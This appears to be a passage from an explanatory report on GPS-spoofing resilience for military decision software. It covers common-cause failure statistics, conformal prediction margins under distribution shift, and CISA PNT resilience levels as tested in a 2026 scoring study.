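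If the software often withheld an answer, commanders would be tempted to switch the rule off, much as officials reportedly overrode the warnings before the Minab strike. Inaction can also be dangerous, as the Patriot battery's failure to fire at Dhahran showed. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what happens when the software gives no answer. An air-defence crew might switch to another radar, while a strike planner could wait.

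### Fifty units and one shared cause

A commander of dispersed units also needs to know how many of them could be wrong at once. Reliability engineers face the same question with backup pumps in a nuclear plant, where one flood can disable them all. Their common-cause model divides each unit's chance of failure into an independent part and a part due to a cause shared by all units.

Suppose that each of 50 units has a one in 1,000 chance of an undetected position error. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unit is wrong is

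1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9 percent

If all errors share one cause, the chance that every unit is wrong at the same time is one in 1,000. The middle column of the table is for the case where a tenth of each unit's risk is shared.

| | Independent errors | One tenth shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong units | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| At least one unit wrong | 4.9% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
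| At least five units wrong | 2 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 50 wrong | 1 in 10^150 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The average is the same in every column, so testing units one at a time would not reveal the difference. Even a small shared part accounts for almost all the risk of a large failure.

Using different position sources reduces the risk of total failure but makes partial failures more frequent. Suppose 25 of 50 units use GPS and the other 25 use terrain matching, each source has a one in 1,000 chance of misleading all its users, and the two fail independently. The chance that at least 25 units are wrong together rises to about one in 500, while the chance that all 50 are wrong falls to one in a million. Much of this benefit disappears if terrain matching takes its starting position from GPS.

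These figures suit accidents better than attacks. For an attack, planners can assume that the shared source has failed and count the units that depend on it. A ground transmitter reaches only part of a front, so the count depends on both where the units are and which receivers they carry.

### Conformal prediction for learned models

Protection levels rely on mathematical models of sensor errors. Engineers usually have no comparable model for the errors of a neural network that, for example, estimates a vehicle's position from a photograph. Conformal prediction instead derives a margin of error from the network's past performance. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version. Engineers test the finished network on *n* examples not used in training and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a margin that should hold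 90 percent of the time, they take the error at place 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest error, say 12 metres. If a new case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked together. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so of being 12 metres or less. The argument works for any network, but a poor network gets a wide margin.

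To guarantee a finite margin that fails at most once in a million cases, engineers need at least 999,999 test examples. The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases, so a network can meet it and still do badly in towns or in snow.

The essential condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information, as if they had been shuffled. Spoofing breaks this condition. Suppose the network also uses the drone's GPS position, and the test examples came from a training ground with genuine signals. If spoofing then shifts the GPS position by 400 metres, the margin stays at 12 metres although nearly every answer is wrong. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states that valid coverage, the promised share of correct margins, cannot in general be guaranteed for arbitrary new data.

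Even ordinary changes in conditions can make uncertainty estimates much less reliable. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target of covering the true value in 95 percent of cases. On familiar data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent of cases on every dataset. Under conditions outside the training data, such as older concrete or an engine fault the model had never seen, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always gave an answer.

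The twelfth method could abstain, and did so in 85 percent of these cases. It stayed near the target on the rest, except that it covered only 67 percent of the few concrete samples it answered. Abstaining is reasonable when the old data provide no information about the new conditions, but a commander would have little use for software that abstains most of the time. These changes were also natural, and an enemy who chooses the error could do more damage.

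Several researchers have relaxed the condition. Barber and colleagues give more weight to recent examples and prove that the loss of coverage is small if those examples are similar enough to the new case. On Australian electricity data, their method kept coverage near 90 percent over a period when the ordinary method's coverage fell far below that. The guarantee is weak under sudden spoofing, because even the most recent genuine data differ from the false data.

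Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow all the data to change slightly and a limited fraction to change arbitrarily. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, explains how the margin grows. If 5 percent of cases may change arbitrarily and the error in the rest may grow by up to 10 metres, a 90 percent margin becomes the 95th percentile of past errors plus 10 metres. If the arbitrary fraction exceeds 10 percent, the method cannot give a finite margin. Spoofing that affects every drone in an area would easily exceed that limit. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, also assume a limited shift, and their method improves coverage by using larger sets of possible answers.

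Engineers can also calibrate on data they have attacked themselves. Qian and Xing (2025) show in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that this can keep coverage between, for example, 87 and 93 percent for a 90 percent target over a range of attack strengths. A stronger attack during calibration moves that range of strengths upwards but does not widen it, so engineers still have to guess how strong the enemy's attack will be.

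*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) gives a guarantee for any change to the input within a fixed radius. A spoofer has no reason to stay within that radius, but a navigation monitor could help to enforce it. With a protection level of 86 metres, for example, a robust conformal method could cover the network's response to errors up to that size. This combination is a proposal, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the monitor failed.

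### Tests so far

None of these decision methods is known to have been publicly tested on a military decision model, though armed forces may have tested them in secret. Kiyani and colleagues tested their decision rule on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, and Wang and Dobriban tested theirs on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks. The risk inequality and the rule of running a military model over every position within the bound are still proposals.

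*Conformal Prediction for Indoor Positioning with Correctness Coverage Guarantees* (2025) describes the closest civil counterpart to the withholding rule, a system that gives directions only when its confidence in a position passes a threshold and otherwise takes more measurements or switches to another method. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) comes closer to military use. Its detection method is for drones that use a learned model to avoid one another, and it monitors the values the model assigns to possible actions. A sudden change in the pattern of these values revealed slow spoofing that detectors using only the sensor data missed.

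Researchers could run a first military test without live weapons. They could replay recordings from an open-air spoofing trial through target-ranking software, then count how often the top recommendation changed and how often the rule withheld it.

### What resilience ratings measure

Buyers of navigation equipment often want a single grade instead of a set of probabilities. The US Department of Homeland Security has a framework with four levels of resilience, which CISA's *Federal Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Services Acquisitions Guidance* (2024) sets out for federal contracts. CISA is the department's cybersecurity agency. Each level includes the requirements of the ones below it:

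- **Level 1:** the system can recover after the threat has gone.
- **Level 2:** it keeps giving a position or time during the threat and excludes sources it has identified as compromised, but its error may grow without limit.
- **Level 3:** its error stays bounded. It compares all its sources, and false data from one cannot corrupt another.
- **Level 4:** its performance does not degrade, and its sources use different technologies so that one threat cannot defeat them all.

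Only Levels 3 and 4 include the kind of bound that a decision's tolerance requires, and neither level sets the bound's size. CISA's model contract leaves blanks for accuracy and integrity, so a Level 3 system could have a bound that suits a convoy but is useless for a strike. The contract also rules out "single point, common cause dependent failure", which is the right requirement for dispersed units. But the guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns civil infrastructure. ATIS's *Industry Update on the IEEE P1952 Standard* (2026) reports that the framework's successor was still in development in May. A revised version of NIST's *Foundational PNT Profile* (2026), a related guide to managing these risks, was open for public comment until 6 July.

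*How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (Baweja, 2026) tested how much such grades depend on the choices behind them. The study simulated seven designs under normal conditions and four kinds of attack. It scored each design in seven categories and combined the scores using 2,000 sets of weights per condition. Under attack, changing the weights changed the top-ranked design in about 1 percent of cases, because the design with the most varied sources was clearly best. Under normal conditions, it did so in 22 percent of cases. A single score is therefore least reliable when designs are closely matched, which is when a buyer most needs it.

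Baweja reports that one design in seven, the most varied, changed level with the threat. It reached Level 3 under jamming and spoofing, Level 2 under meaconing and Level 0 under normal conditions, where it had no chance to show that it could recover. That Level 0 score comes from Baweja's own scoring rule, which takes the lowest of the seven category scores, and not from the official framework. The other six designs stayed at Level 0 throughout, so the level varied for the only design that ever scored above 0.

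Baweja also built a deliberately misleading example, in which a simple GPS receiver whose maker claimed all seven protective techniques scored 0.69, while a sturdier receiver with inertial sensors scored 0.34. The simple receiver's error was unbounded in every simulated attack. The example shows that claims can inflate a score, but not how often they do. In another design, four satellite receivers counted as four independent sources until the calculation allowed for a shared cause, which reduced the count to one.

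All these results come from a simplified simulation that did not model position accuracy. Baweja recommends publishing the separate category scores and a level for each threat. A military planner would also need to know how large the bound on position error becomes, minute by minute, after a stated attack begins. Unlike a level or a score, that bound can be compared directly with the position error acceptable for a decision.
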